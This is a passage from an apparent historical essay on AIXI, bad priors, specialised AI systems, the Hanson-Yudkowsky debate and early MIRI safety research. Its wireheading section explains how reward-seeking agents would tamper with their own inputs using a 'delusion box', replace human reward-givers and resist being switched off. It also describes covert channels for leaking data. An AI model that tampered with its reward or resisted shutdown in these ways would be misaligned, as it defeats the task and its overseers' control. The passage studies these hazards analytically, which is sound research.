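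It matched or beat two rival general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight problems. Active-LZ could not play noughts and crosses in reasonable time because it has to list every possible observation at each step.

Veness and colleagues also tested how much the tree search contributed by replacing it with a simpler planner that tries each action and then continues at random. The average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 in extended tiger but hardly changed on most other problems. They think the change was usually small because their test problems were modest ones, where an accurate model of the environment mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

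Pac-Man was the hardest test. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the agent sensed only nearby walls, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, the smell of food within a few steps, and whether a power pill was in effect. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version, but the agent's score kept rising with more experience and more search.

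### What limited the approximation

Veness and colleagues say that their agent will do badly wherever a tree of limited depth cannot predict the environment well, and that it is unrealistic to expect the current version to cope with real images or sound. In Pac-Man, the predictor used the last 96 bits, which covered fewer than four moves at 26 bits each. In a greyscale photograph at the usual 8 bits per pixel, 96 bits would cover only twelve pixels, and even a small photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. Deeper trees are possible, but learning a large one can take a prohibitive amount of experience.

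The agent also lost AIXI's ability to explore without a separate rule. AIXI explores because it plans far enough ahead to count the later benefits of new knowledge. An agent that looks only four moves ahead misses most of those benefits, and a much longer search would take too much computation. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random some of the time. In Pac-Man nearly all its early moves were random, and after 100,000 moves about 37 per cent still were. Random moves do no lasting harm in a video game that restarts, but they would be a poor way to explore a place such as a building site, where mistakes can cause permanent damage.

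They were still optimistic about larger problems. Their prototype ran the search on four to eight processor cores, and early results suggested that the agent could learn to sample better moves than random ones. They also noted that any two predictors of this kind can be averaged into a third, so other researchers could add more powerful ones without changing the rest of the design. None of this had been shown to work on problems much larger than Pac-Man. The paper shows that an agent derived from AIXI can learn several small tasks from scratch, and it identifies the predictor as the part that most needs replacing.

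### Priors that make AIXI fail

Unlimited computing power would not solve another problem with AIXI. Its weights depend on the choice of the universal computer U, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a bad choice can be disastrous for AIXI. Hutter had treated the choice as harmless in his 2003 article, as it largely is for prediction.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, even a foolish one such as always pulling the left of two levers. They then imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it goes to hell, as in Hutter's earlier example, and every later reward is zero. The dogmatic prior, as they call it, gives this environment a very large weight but still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it counts as universal.

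Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the left lever gives a reward of 0.02 per pull, and the right lever would give 1. The agent assigns probability 0.99 to the environment with the threat of hell and 0.01 to the ordinary mixture of environments. Pulling the right lever is then worth at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Pulling the left lever is worth about 0.02, so the agent pulls the left lever.

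The agent's experience never corrects this belief, because both possibilities predict the same observations as long as it pulls the left lever. The agent could learn that there is no hell only by pulling the right lever, which it never does. It would give up the policy only if it came to expect almost no reward from it, in this example less than about 0.01.

The computer that defines such a prior need not make ordinary programs much longer. In this example, it adds about seven bits. That would add at most 2.4 to Solomonoff induction's total squared error over an infinite sequence, but it can cause AIXI to pull the wrong lever for its whole lifetime.

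Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime. It scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way with equal weight, so every policy counts as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl from taking any action.

### Whether AIXI is still optimal

AIXI still has the highest average reward under whichever prior it uses. This is much less impressive if the prior can be almost anything. An AIXI built with one prior can get close to the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score when the score is weighted by a different prior. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some prior.

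Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not set it apart either, because Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. If a rival policy does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions at some point. There is also a computable environment that leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the given policy's action and 0 forever for the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it does not match or beat the given policy in every environment.

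Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of U. They call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence but say it may still serve as a gold standard.

The paper, which Hutter co-wrote, also contains much of the argument in AIXI's defence, which is that the computers behind these priors are unnatural and nobody would choose one by accident. This is plausible, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. One could call a computer natural if short programs can translate between it and a reference computer, but someone would still have to choose the reference. An earlier attempt to derive a natural choice mathematically failed.

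AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. In some environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent of this type approaches the best possible performance if it plans further and further ahead.

The more practical defence is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. BayesExp, designed by the computer scientist Tor Lattimore, does this, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero whichever U its designers choose. However, it must sometimes take actions that it predicts are very likely to lower its reward or be dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent stuck in an inescapable trap satisfies it easily.

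A decade later, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues gave much the same answer in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as part of the world. They accept that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and they recommend extra exploration through methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

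Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, every policy is one that AIXI would follow under some prior. The prediction that a superintelligence will behave like AIXI therefore rules out no behaviour until someone specifies which priors are allowed.

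## The case for many specialised parts, 1986 to 2015

The idea that intelligence comes from many specialised parts is older than AIXI and began as a theory of the human mind. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set it out in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Later supporters added arguments from mathematics, economics and software engineering, and could cite the most successful AI systems of their time as evidence.

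### Minsky's theory of the mind

Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent. He called these agents, but they are nearly the opposite of a general agent, since each does only one simple job.

His first example is a child building a tower of blocks. A process called Builder starts three others. Begin picks a spot for the tower, Add puts another block on top, and End decides whether the tower is tall enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put, which rely on simpler processes for seeing, grasping and moving. Builder only switches other processes on and off and contains no knowledge of towers, so the skill lies in how the processes work together.

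Minsky also had to explain how the parts settle a conflict when none of them is in charge. He discusses an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which someone pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one. Five-year-olds usually think there is now more water, while seven-year-olds know that the amount is the same. In Minsky's account, the younger child judges by height alone. The older child also has a process that detects how thin the new jar is. The two processes give conflicting answers and cancel out, so the decision passes to a third, which uses the child's memory that nobody added or removed any water. On this account, the older child has learned a better way to manage existing knowledge.

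Minsky concluded that intelligence gets its power from diversity, not from "any single, perfect principle". His book offers possible mechanisms rather than experiments, and his theory is flexible enough to explain almost any behaviour. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby takes a similar view, writing that evolution has packed the brain with "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics".

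Even if brains are made of many specialised parts, engineers may not be able to build such parts separately. Find and Grasp develop together in one child and would be useless on their own, whereas a chess engine can play chess without any other program.

### Deep Blue, Watson and Stanley

The best-known AI systems of the following 25 years looked more like Minsky's picture than like AIXI. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It combined a search program with 480 purpose-built chips, a library of openings and a database of endgames. The search program looked ahead through possible moves, skipping those that could not affect its choice. The chips generated legal moves and scored the resulting positions, using about 8,000 features such as the safety of the king. Together, the program and chips examined 100 to 200 million positions a second.

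The search method works for many two-player games. But the engineers had built the rules of chess and the scoring features into the chips, so they could not have used the chips for draughts.

Watson, another IBM system, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It used more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing evidence. Some programs worked out what kind of answer a clue called for, and others searched a large collection of texts for candidates. Many separate scorers then rated each candidate, for instance on whether it fitted the dates in the clue. A statistical model trained on old *Jeopardy!* questions combined these ratings into a confidence score, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if the score was high enough.

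Watson answered Toronto to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" when the correct answer was Chicago. It had learned to give category titles little weight, because on *Jeopardy!* they are often a poor guide to the answer. When IBM adapted Watson to medicine, the company could keep the general procedure, but it needed medical texts, new training questions and new programs for recognising medical terms.

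Stanley, a self-driving car from Stanford University, won a 132-mile desert race in 2005. It ran about thirty software modules at the same time. Lasers mapped the ground just ahead, other sensors tracked the car's position, a planner chose a path and a controller steered. The lasers' range was too short for fast driving, so Stanley also used a camera. Its software learned the colour of the ground that the lasers had found to be drivable, then searched the camera images for similar ground further away. It learned new colours as the desert changed.

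Stanley could not drive in traffic. For a 2007 race through mock city streets, the Stanford team had to add software to track moving cars and rules for handling junctions. Anyone building one machine to drive, play chess and answer quiz questions would have had to start with three almost unrelated programs.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In 1996 the mathematician David Wolpert published a theorem showing that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every problem counts equally. This seemed to explain why engineers needed a different method for each problem. Wolpert and William Macready extended the result to search in 1997. Critics of Legg and Hutter's definition relied on these results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

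Suppose a learner has seen three bits, all zeros, and has to predict the fourth. Only two four-bit sequences fit, 0000 and 0001. If all sequences are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time whatever it predicts. The same is true after a thousand zeros, because for every sequence in which the next guess is right, there is another with the same past in which it is wrong.

A learner can therefore succeed only if its assumptions suit the problem. This seems to favour specialised methods, since assumptions that help in chess may be useless for understanding speech.

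AIXI breaks the tie between such worlds by giving more weight to shorter programs. Suppose the shortest program that prints zeros forever is 20 bits long, and the shortest that prints a thousand zeros and then a 1 is 30 bits long, because it must also store the number 1,000. AIXI gives the first program 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, then after a thousand zeros it would give another zero a probability of about 0.999.

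Equal weights are also a strong assumption, because they imply a world where almost every sequence looks like coin tosses and there is almost nothing to learn. Fewer than one in 500,000 sequences of a given length can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself.

The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to combinations of specialists. A program that chooses the best specialist for each problem is itself a method, so its average performance across all possible problems is no better than any other method's. Legg's 2006 theorem shows that very general predictors must be complex, but the no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to expect a general learner to need many parts. They also leave open whether one set of assumptions, such as a preference for simplicity, is good enough for most real problems.

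### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took up this practical question in a series of blog posts in 2008. They mainly debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later material.

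Hanson thought the difference between a system's content and its architecture mattered a great deal. He used "content" to mean the many small, separable features, such as facts and routines, and "architecture" to mean the overall design, which is hard to change one piece at a time. If progress comes mainly from content, many developers can share improvements and no project is likely to get far ahead.

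Hanson took part of his case from Douglas Lenat, who had built EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb. Lenat concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand until the system had enough to read and learn on its own. Hanson found this plausible. In his own experience, AI researchers kept reinventing a few architectures and then put too little content into them.

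Hanson also compared minds to cities. A planner could probably improve on the layout of New York, but few people would move to an empty city with better streets. A city works mostly because of many details that depend on one another, and Hanson expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason. He admitted that great insights into the architecture of minds would speed this up, but doubted that there were enough of them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even this would be far too little for one project to overtake the world.

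Hanson put the point more broadly in a 2014 post quoted in Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He described intelligence as a name for being better at many mental tasks "by using many good mental modules", so that there is no one place to improve it.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two species have similar brain areas and separated only a few million years ago. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. He inferred that a fairly small change in design can produce a very large change in ability. He also thought that a mind missing one crucial part might fail completely, just as a phone call with one wrong digit does not reach the right person.

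He also argued that some insights make content much easier to acquire. Calculus simplified many problems, and the scientific method helped people discover facts in every field. An architecture that learned faster could collect its own content. In his view, Cyc lacked the hidden processes that make knowledge useful in a brain, and entering more facts would not supply them. He thought intelligence looked like a mass of details only because nobody understood it yet, as chemistry had to the alchemists.

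Yudkowsky accepted that the brain contains many specialised systems, but he held that they have to work together to produce any one human ability. He compared a machine with human-like skill in a single field to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Deep Blue could play chess because it did so in an inhuman way. He thought research in biology would need an architecture general enough for many other kinds of work.

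The comparison with chimpanzees is suggestive, but it does not show which change mattered. Hanson thought it was the ability to preserve knowledge that had previously died with its owner. If so, much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is knowledge that people have accumulated since. AI Impacts, a research group, reports his later view that several modest improvements in the brain led to language and culture, without a clear difference in the brain's architecture. Neither account shows how many insights an engineer would need.

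Yudkowsky gave a growing child as an example of a good architecture that takes in raw data. Hanson replied that genes also tell a baby which patterns to look for, and that parents teach it a great deal. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some built-in assumptions, but expected it to need fewer than a baby does.

Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, which never reached the stage of learning mainly on its own. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later LessWrong post that grades the debate's predictions, lists Cyc's promise among the questions that are fairly easy to settle. A commenter on the post thinks Hanson's model implied that each skill would need its own engineering, and therefore that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could not work.

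That may be unfair to Hanson, since knowledge a network learns from data is still content. His general claim about content could be true even though Lenat's method of supplying it failed. Yudkowsky did not foresee the success of neural networks either. When someone asked whether he was using them, he replied "emphatically not", because he wanted to understand how an AI worked before building it.

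### Goertzel's cooperating components

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, thought AIXI left out the most important part of the problem. Tomasik quotes him as saying that dealing with limited time and memory "is actually critical to intelligence". Goertzel thought AI would be trivial without those limits.

His own design, OpenCog, is an attempt to cope with them by combining several kinds of program that share a store of knowledge, a network of concepts and links. One program reasons with uncertain statements. Another generates small programs, keeps those that work best and varies them to produce more. A third divides the system's attention among the items in the store. Useful items gain importance, and the system eventually forgets those that remain unimportant.

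Suppose a household robot that stores 10,000 facts is looking for a lost toy. The reasoning program would have about 50 million pairs of facts to consider, but only 1,225 if the attention program first picked out the 50 most relevant facts. If the robot still has no rule that predicts where the toy is, the program generator can look for one in the record of earlier searches. The reasoning program can then reject unpromising candidates before the robot spends time testing them. Goertzel called this mutual help "cognitive synergy".

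Unlike Deep Blue's chips, each of OpenCog's components was meant to help with many kinds of task. Goertzel, who designed the system, expected a general agent that was also a hybrid. His design therefore supports the prediction that the first superintelligence will combine many parts, but not that those parts will be narrow experts.

Failed attempts to run anything like AIXI at scale support Goertzel's claim about limits, but they do not show that the solution must have several components, since a single efficient learner would also save time and memory. Synergy makes his design hard to test one part at a time, because each part may look weak until the others work. By 2015, OpenCog had not shown anything close to a human range of abilities.

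### Tomasik's forecast of an economy of software

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, first published his essay in 2014. As a student he had dismissed existing AI programs as "just a bunch of hacks". He changed his mind when he learned more about the brain, whose algorithms could look just as unintelligent up close. He then found it plausible that many narrow programs, joined in the right way, could produce broad AI.

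He expected AI over the next thirty years to resemble factory automation or the growth of the Internet, with people improving one routine process after another instead of building individual agents with goals. His example was a population of bots that edit Wikipedia in increasingly sophisticated ways. No single bot would need to be very intelligent, but software as a whole could do remarkable things. He thought superhuman intelligence might still be spread across many interacting systems even after a century.

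In November 2015 he added that he was leaning further towards this view. Unsupervised common-sense behaviour seemed to him much harder to build than tools for particular fields, so he expected very powerful tools long before competent autonomous agents. He also suspected that the "unified agent" models MIRI studied might be somewhat inaccurate even for a true AGI.

Tomasik said he was not an expert on all the arguments, and he did not rule out that a single project could suddenly take the lead. He thought some of MIRI's work was still worth doing early, partly because he might be wrong that progress would be slow. He also did not expect an economy of software to remain under human control, since people have often been unable to stop economic and technological change.

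One of Tomasik's own imagined futures also ends with agents. In it, companies improve personal digital assistants until the assistants can predict what their owners want and carry out tasks for them. By 2095 the assistants are nearly complete copies of their owners, and by 2110 they run most of the world. He presents this as a story to provoke thought, but it shows how gradually improving a tool could produce an agent.

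Stanley is a simpler example of an assembly that behaves like an agent. The car as a whole chose its actions to reach the finish, although none of its thirty modules had the goal of winning the race.

### From specialised systems to a superintelligence

By 2011, the success of specialised systems was good evidence about how to win a chess match, a quiz or a race. Each contest rewarded a single ability, so engineers had little reason to build any other. But a superintelligence would need to do well at nearly everything, and the easiest way to build one ability may not be the easiest way to build thousands.

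Suppose that a specialised system takes 100 engineer-years to build for each field, while a general learner takes 100,000 engineer-years to develop and then one more for each field. For chess alone, the specialised system takes about a thousandth of the work. The totals are equal at about 1,010 fields, and at 5,000 the general learner needs 105,000 engineer-years while the specialised systems need 500,000. An observer who saw only the first few hundred fields would conclude that specialised systems require less work.

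The figures are invented, and supporters of an assembly could dispute them. Engineers may be able to reuse parts, so that each new field takes less work than the last. Software might take over the work of building specialised systems, a possibility that Eric Drexler later developed into a forecast of AI as a set of services. Hanson could also reply that no amount of work would produce the general learner, because no architecture learns well in every field. The inference from specialised systems to an assembly needs a premise of this kind, about how much work each approach takes or about what is possible. Deep Blue and Watson could not establish such a premise, because nobody had built a general learner of similar ability to compare them with.

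In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that one neural network design, with the same settings for every game, had learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. In 29 of them it reached at least three-quarters of a professional games tester's score. The team trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so each trained network was still a special-purpose system. But they could use the same learning program for every game, whereas Deep Blue's engineers would have had to write a new program to play draughts.

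## The dispute over what safety researchers should study, 2011 to 2017

When DeepMind published its Atari results in 2015, safety researchers had spent four years working out what an agent like AIXI would do if somebody could build one. Much of what they found was alarming, but whether it applied to real machines depended on how closely those machines would resemble AIXI. The disagreement about the first superintelligence therefore also became a disagreement about what to study.

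### Agents that seize their own reward

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what an AIXI-like agent would do if it could change its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses, which the agent can program to replace any observation or reward with one it chooses. The box represents any real way of doing this, such as holding a photograph in front of a camera or running a wire into the circuit that registers reward.

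The reward that AIXI maximises is a number that arrives at its input. A world containing a delusion box is still a computable environment, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses, and the agent can learn from experience what the box does. The agent can then either earn rewards by doing its task or set the box to deliver the highest possible reward at every step. Doing the task can't yield more reward than that, so using the box is the better plan if enough time remains to make up for the effort of setting it.

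Suppose a cleaning robot can receive at most 1 point per step and averages 0.7 by cleaning. Setting the box takes ten steps, during which the robot earns nothing, and the box then gives it 1 point per step. Over 20 steps, cleaning earns 14 points and the box earns 10, but over 1,000 steps, cleaning earns 700 and the box earns 990. The box is better whenever the robot plans more than 33 steps ahead. If the robot thinks the box has only an 80 per cent chance of working, and expects no points if it fails, it has to plan more than 80 steps ahead before tampering is worthwhile. AIXI explores well because it plans far ahead, which also makes it more likely to tamper.

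Changing what the agent pursues does not necessarily help. An agent that judges from its observations whether it has reached a goal can use the box to make it appear that it has. An agent that tries to predict its next observation can have the box show a blank screen forever. Of the agents Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

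Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They concluded that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Once its inputs guarantee the maximum reward, it can lose reward only if it stops running. Such an agent would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare this behaviour to experiments of the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. The rats kept pressing it and stopped eating. Researchers call the behaviour "wireheading" in machines too, but the comparison can mislead because the rat neglects something it needs, while the agent does exactly what its equation requires. The mistake was made by the designers, who wanted a clean floor but gave the agent a number to maximise instead.

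Ring and Orseau reasoned about ideal agents and ran no experiment. Their conclusion applies to a real system only if the system pursues its reward signal, can learn how to tamper with it, and plans far enough ahead to benefit from tampering. Within those limits the result has held up, and *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a later paper that presents a design based on AIXI, takes it as a starting point.

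### Two proposed remedies

In many proposals for AIXI-like agents, a person gives the reward. Daniel Dewey pointed out in 2011 that this makes the person part of the environment that generates the reward, and that AIXI-like agents will look for such parts and modify them. A human user gets tired, forgets and raises his standards, so the agent would try to replace him with a machine that presses the reward button at every step.

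Dewey proposed a different kind of agent, a value learner, which receives no reward. It starts out unsure which of many utility functions it should serve. (A utility function gives each possible course of events a number that states how good it is.) The agent treats what it observes as evidence about which function is right, and values a course of events *h* at

Σ P(U | h) · U(h), summed over the candidate utility functions U

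Suppose a household robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its owner mainly wants quiet and a 40 per cent chance that she mainly wants clean carpets. Vacuuming is worth −10 in the first case and 10 in the second, so vacuuming immediately is worth −2 on average. If the robot asks her first, it loses 1 point for the interruption but vacuums only if she wants it to, so asking is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 on average. The robot therefore asks. This design also has no reward button that the robot could take over.

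The designers still have to specify what counts as evidence of the owner's preferences, and a careless choice would bring back the original problem. If the robot treats whatever she says as final, it might succeed by persuading her to want something easy to provide.

Bill Hibbard offered another remedy in 2012. He showed that an agent can avoid wireheading if it has some advance knowledge of its environment and a utility function instead of a reward, and if the designers define that function in terms of the agent's internal model of the world. In his design, the agent first learns a model from its history, and only then acts to bring about outcomes with high utility in that model.

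If the cleaning robot holds a picture of a spotless floor in front of its camera, its model still contains a dirty floor behind the picture, so a utility function that counts dirt in the model gives the trick no value. Muehlhauser and Hibbard think people resist drugs similarly, because they can foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they now consider bad.

Hibbard's conditions remove the reason to tamper, but somebody then has to find "floor" and "dirt" in a model that the machine built itself. This may be easy in a game with a known board, but a model learned from years of camera images may have no single part that corresponds to dirt.

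### An agent that is part of the world

A more basic limitation of AIXI's equation is that nothing in the environment can alter the computation that chooses the actions. A real agent runs on a chip, so it is part of the world it reasons about, and the world can change it. Safety researchers call this embeddedness.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with the anvil problem. In this thought experiment, AIXI runs on an impossibly powerful chip inside a robot, and the robot considers dropping an anvil on the chip to see what happens. AIXI predicts what it would observe afterwards and how much reward it would get. It cannot predict that its observations would end, because every program it considers supplies an observation and a reward in every cycle.

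Allowing programs that stop would not help much. A program that stops when the anvil lands needs extra instructions to do so. If these take 20 bits, it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same program without them. The two make identical predictions until the anvil lands, so no earlier observation can change the ratio of their weights.

AIXI cannot compare itself with the chip either, because no computable hypothesis can contain AIXI. The computable version, AIXItl, has a similar problem because its program is longer than any of the programs it considers. It could learn much about its circuits by looking in a mirror and still not connect them with its reasoning. Critics inferred that such an agent would see no point in upgrading its memory and might dismantle its lower half for spare parts.

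An AIXI specialist, writing anonymously on LessWrong in 2014, thought the objection failed because AIXI can represent its death as a world in which, once the anvil has landed, every observation is black and every reward is the lowest possible. If it finds that world likely, it will keep away from anvils. Like a child, it may not know about the danger before its first accident, so its designers can act as parents do and give it a very low reward, the equivalent of pain, whenever it tries something risky. Other kinds of damage need no special treatment. If an accident makes the command for the left arm move the right one, AIXI can learn the new connection like any other fact about its environment.

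AIXI's ability to learn from pain is a good answer to the claim that it is bound to destroy itself. Pain from a dropped hammer would favour programs in which heavier objects hurt more, and those programs would predict that an anvil would hurt more than the hammer. But this works only if AIXI can learn from a milder version of the danger or from a teacher who already knows about it. A command that erases the agent's memory, for example, may cause no pain beforehand.

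Such an agent also learns the lesson through its reward signal, which it has an incentive to control. The specialist accepted that AIXI might learn to tamper with the signal. Its designers could discourage tampering by punishing early attempts, the specialist thought, but this deterrence might be very hard to keep up for long.

The specialist answered that a chip able to run AIXI would never need an upgrade. That is true, but such a chip is imaginary. A real agent has limited time and memory, and it may have to judge whether a change to its own program would make it reason better or worse. AIXI provides no method for making that judgement.

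### MIRI's research agenda and its forum

MIRI focused its research on gaps of this kind. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein listed four problems in designing highly reliable agents. One was how an agent should model a world that contains it. Another was decision theory, including how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice by reading its code.

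The agenda also covered logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about mathematical statements that an agent has not had time to check. AIXI never faces this problem, because it has unlimited time. An ordinary computer asked for a distant digit of π has to act before it knows the answer, and it seems sensible to give each possible value a probability of one tenth until the calculation is done. The last of the four problems was Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor cannot predict exactly what the successor will do, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves, but it still needs a reason to trust the successor. Separate parts of the agenda dealt with designs that tolerate their makers' errors and with how to specify values.

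On 18 March 2015, MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* announced a public website for research on agent foundations. It quotes a welcome post by Patrick LaVictoire, *Welcome, new contributors*. LaVictoire wanted foundations that would still work when a machine could solve problems better than its developers, modify itself and build successors. Many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory. Early articles had titles such as "Predictors that don't try to manipulate you(?)" and "Modeling goal stability in machine learning".

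The forum's rules originally listed recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning as off-topic. In the comments on the announcement, *New forum for MIRI research*, a critic called this an ivory tower and refused to take part. The organisers reworded the rule to allow only advances that applied directly to MIRI's research. The critic still objected, doubting that safety research for very intelligent machines could develop separately from work on AI.

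### Engineers or unlimited computing first

The critic expected the first superintelligences to be "some hodge-podge integration of multiple techniques", and so doubted that a safety proof for an ideal agent would apply to them. AI research had produced many special-purpose systems but no single practical method for general intelligence, and psychology suggested that human minds also combined many methods. The critic thought AIXI had shown that the theory of general intelligence was easy and that all the difficulty lay in making it practical.

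The critic wanted MIRI to work with engineers on existing products, such as the recommendation systems at Google and Facebook, which might be showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. Building a system whose suggestions stayed within its makers' values would do some good immediately and teach researchers something about the larger problem. The critic also expected AGI within 10 to 15 years, between 2025 and 2030, and warned that theory developed in isolation would be useless until it was nearly finished.

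The main reply came from a contributor who was working for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI. They welcomed small experiments in teaching machines human values, and agreed that current algorithms should inform much safety research. But they argued that a safe design is easier to find if computing power is unlimited, and that it is hard to say much about the practical problem before solving this easier one. In their view, researchers could first design a safe system around Solomonoff induction, then ask whether deep learning predicts well enough to replace Solomonoff induction in that design.

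The critic answered that everything is easier with an infinitely powerful computer, and that nobody has one. The critic also noted that the Monte Carlo AIXI paper itself explains why that agent would not scale to real problems.

Both appealed to the history of computing. The MIRI contributor said that Alan Turing had worked out the basics of computer science before sufficiently general computers existed. The critic replied that Charles Babbage had designed a general computing machine almost a century before Turing, and that companies had sold special-purpose calculating machines for decades. Someone else added that Babbage never finished his machine, and that Konrad Zuse, who built the first working computer, also had practical aims and may not have known of Turing's work.

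The critic was right that people could conceive of a general computer without Turing's theory. But Turing also proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Babbage could have kept improving his gears without discovering this. The proof applies to Zuse's computer and every later one, whether or not their builders knew of it. MIRI hoped for results of this kind, although a theorem about reward-seeking agents would apply to fewer machines.

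The MIRI contributor also replied to the hodge-podge prediction itself, arguing that a combination of techniques works when it meets some standard, such as making accurate predictions on new data. Safety researchers can design around the standard without knowing which techniques will meet it, much as a programmer can use a sorting routine without knowing how it sorts. The safety argument still holds if someone replaces a component with a better one that meets the same standard.

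This would make work on ideal agents useful even if the first superintelligence is a combination of special-purpose systems, but only if the standard includes everything the safety argument depends on. Suppose a system checks its own plans for danger with a network in place of Solomonoff induction, and the network is right 99.9 per cent of the time on ordinary plans. If the system searches through a million plans for the one with the best forecast, it may well pick one that the network has got badly wrong. The contributor saw part of this problem. He or she warned against trusting past performance when circumstances change, and added that a superintelligence might face decisions for which no training data exist.

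The critic preferred to avoid building artificial agents altogether. People would instead use powerful tools to increase their own intelligence, and inspect the tools' internal processes as they ran. Others doubted that this was stable, because people could carry out a disastrous plan that a tool recommended, and somebody else might build an agent anyway. Drexler later developed a fuller safety case for services that are not agents.

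### Models that nobody intends to build

One participant defended AIXI by quoting Muehlhauser and Hibbard's *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*. They value AIXI, even if nobody ever builds an approximation to it, because it was the first model of intelligent behaviour across many domains that was precise enough for formal arguments about whole classes of agents. AIXI also explores and learns its own model of the world, which they expect future systems will need to do.

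Muehlhauser and Hibbard take their precedent from computer security. In 1973, Butler Lampson described the confinement problem of how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. He pointed out that a program could leak data without sending a message, for example by varying how heavily it used the computer so that another program could read the pattern. Later researchers worked on closing such channels. Muehlhauser and Hibbard hope that hazards discovered in AIXI-like agents will prompt similar work before anyone builds a dangerous machine.

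But engineers could test both the leaks Lampson described and the repairs, because the leaks were possible on computers people already used. In 2014 nobody could test whether a capable general agent would seize its reward.

### Soares on diamonds and chess

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, explained its method that July in the essay *MIRI's Approach*. He asked readers to imagine having a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to laboratories and robotic factories, and the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. He argued that nobody would know what program to write, so more computing power alone would not solve the problem.

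AIXI does not solve the problem, because it maximises a reward signal and so has a reason to fool any sensors that reward it for diamonds. Hibbard's remedy would define the goal in terms of diamonds in the agent's model of the world. But if the designers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the agent then learns physics in which atoms are not basic objects, it would need a way to identify the same diamonds in its new model.

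Soares used chess as his historical example. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must be a fraud, partly because he thought no mechanism could choose moves in a game whose course was not fixed in advance. The machine was a fraud, with a person hiding inside. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by examining every continuation, and how a practical program could look a limited distance ahead and estimate the rest. His description replaced a confusion with a clear problem, but a strong chess program was still hard to write, and Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 47 years later.

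The example supports MIRI's claim that unlimited computing can be a useful first assumption, but it also shows that practical systems then have to build on the resulting theory. Deep Blue's search descended from the procedure that Shannon described, so its engineers knew from his theory what they were approximating. DeepMind's Atari program was based on Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had published in 1989, before AIXI existed. If powerful systems came from that tradition, it might not be obvious how to apply a solution for an idealised agent to them.

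### Christiano's proposal to start from known techniques

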